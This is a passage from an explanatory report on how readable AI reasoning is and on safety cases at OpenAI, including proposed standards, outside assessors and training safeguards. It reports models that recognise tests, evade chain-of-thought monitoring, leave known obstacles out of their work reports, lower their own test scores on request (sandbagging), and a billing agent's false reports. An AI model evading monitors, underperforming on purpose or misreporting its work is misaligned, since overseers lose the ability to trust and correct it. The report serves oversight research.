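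Monitorability fell again with OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, this time without a general improvement in behaviour. According to the company's summary of its tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, as the billing agent did with its fortieth test.

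According to thezvi, OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to fix this, though he accepts that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. OpenAI says it is studying what affects monitorability and how to measure it better. It has also shown that it will hold back a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

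### A standard for readable reasoning

Some critics would restrict how developers build models. When The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible, and promised to share more about the architecture later.

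Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He thought it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will, Kahn reports. Supporters of such a standard believe that written reasoning is worth protecting and that developers can still protect it. The standard would be pointless if models become unreadable simply by becoming more capable, which is roughly what Pachocki forecasts.

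The specifications would be hard to write. A ban on recurrent depth would miss other techniques, such as Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the latest few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of what came between. A limit on how much computation a model can do before each token would cover more designs, but wouldn't stop a model from leaving out its real reasons. Requiring a minimum score on a monitorability test would target monitorability more directly, but developers might train towards the test, and Astra could lower its own score on one such test when told to.

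Developers also have commercial reasons to hide reasoning. Looped models need less computing power, and a model with less visible reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training on its text. A company that kept its models readable would be at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same, which is why Kokotajlo wanted a common standard. OpenAI's rule about keeping reasoning from graders covers one part of what such a standard might include, but it applies only to OpenAI.

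### Safety cases before training continues

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases, an approach that people with very different views of transparency could support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from other industries where failures can be deadly.

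A safety case for the billing agent might claim that it can't release faulty software unnoticed. One argument for this is that a monitor reads all of the agent's reasoning and catches nearly every false report. Another is that a separate computer, which the agent can't reach, runs an untouched copy of the forty tests before each release. The second argument hardly depends on transparency, so a pessimist could accept it. Arguments like the second are harder to find for more capable systems and for work that is harder to test, so more of the safety case must rest on evidence about what the model is thinking.

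OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

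OpenAI's initial guidelines call for stronger isolation and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run, among other measures, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI also wants developers to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and to block further progress if test recognition crosses set thresholds. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't govern decisions such as the release of Astra.

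By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. An outsider would need to see the safety cases to know how much they prove.

The four outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI that month may provide some of that evidence, since their work is meant to complement the safety cases. thezvi lists the four claims that Apollo Research will test:

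- Training did not reward the model for subverting oversight.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The last claim is about transparency. The others partly depend on it, because a model that can hide its reasoning could pass the tests and leave a clean record of internal use. Given the sandbagging results, the transparency claim will be hard to support for any misconduct that needs little written reasoning.

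thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September, which was independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.
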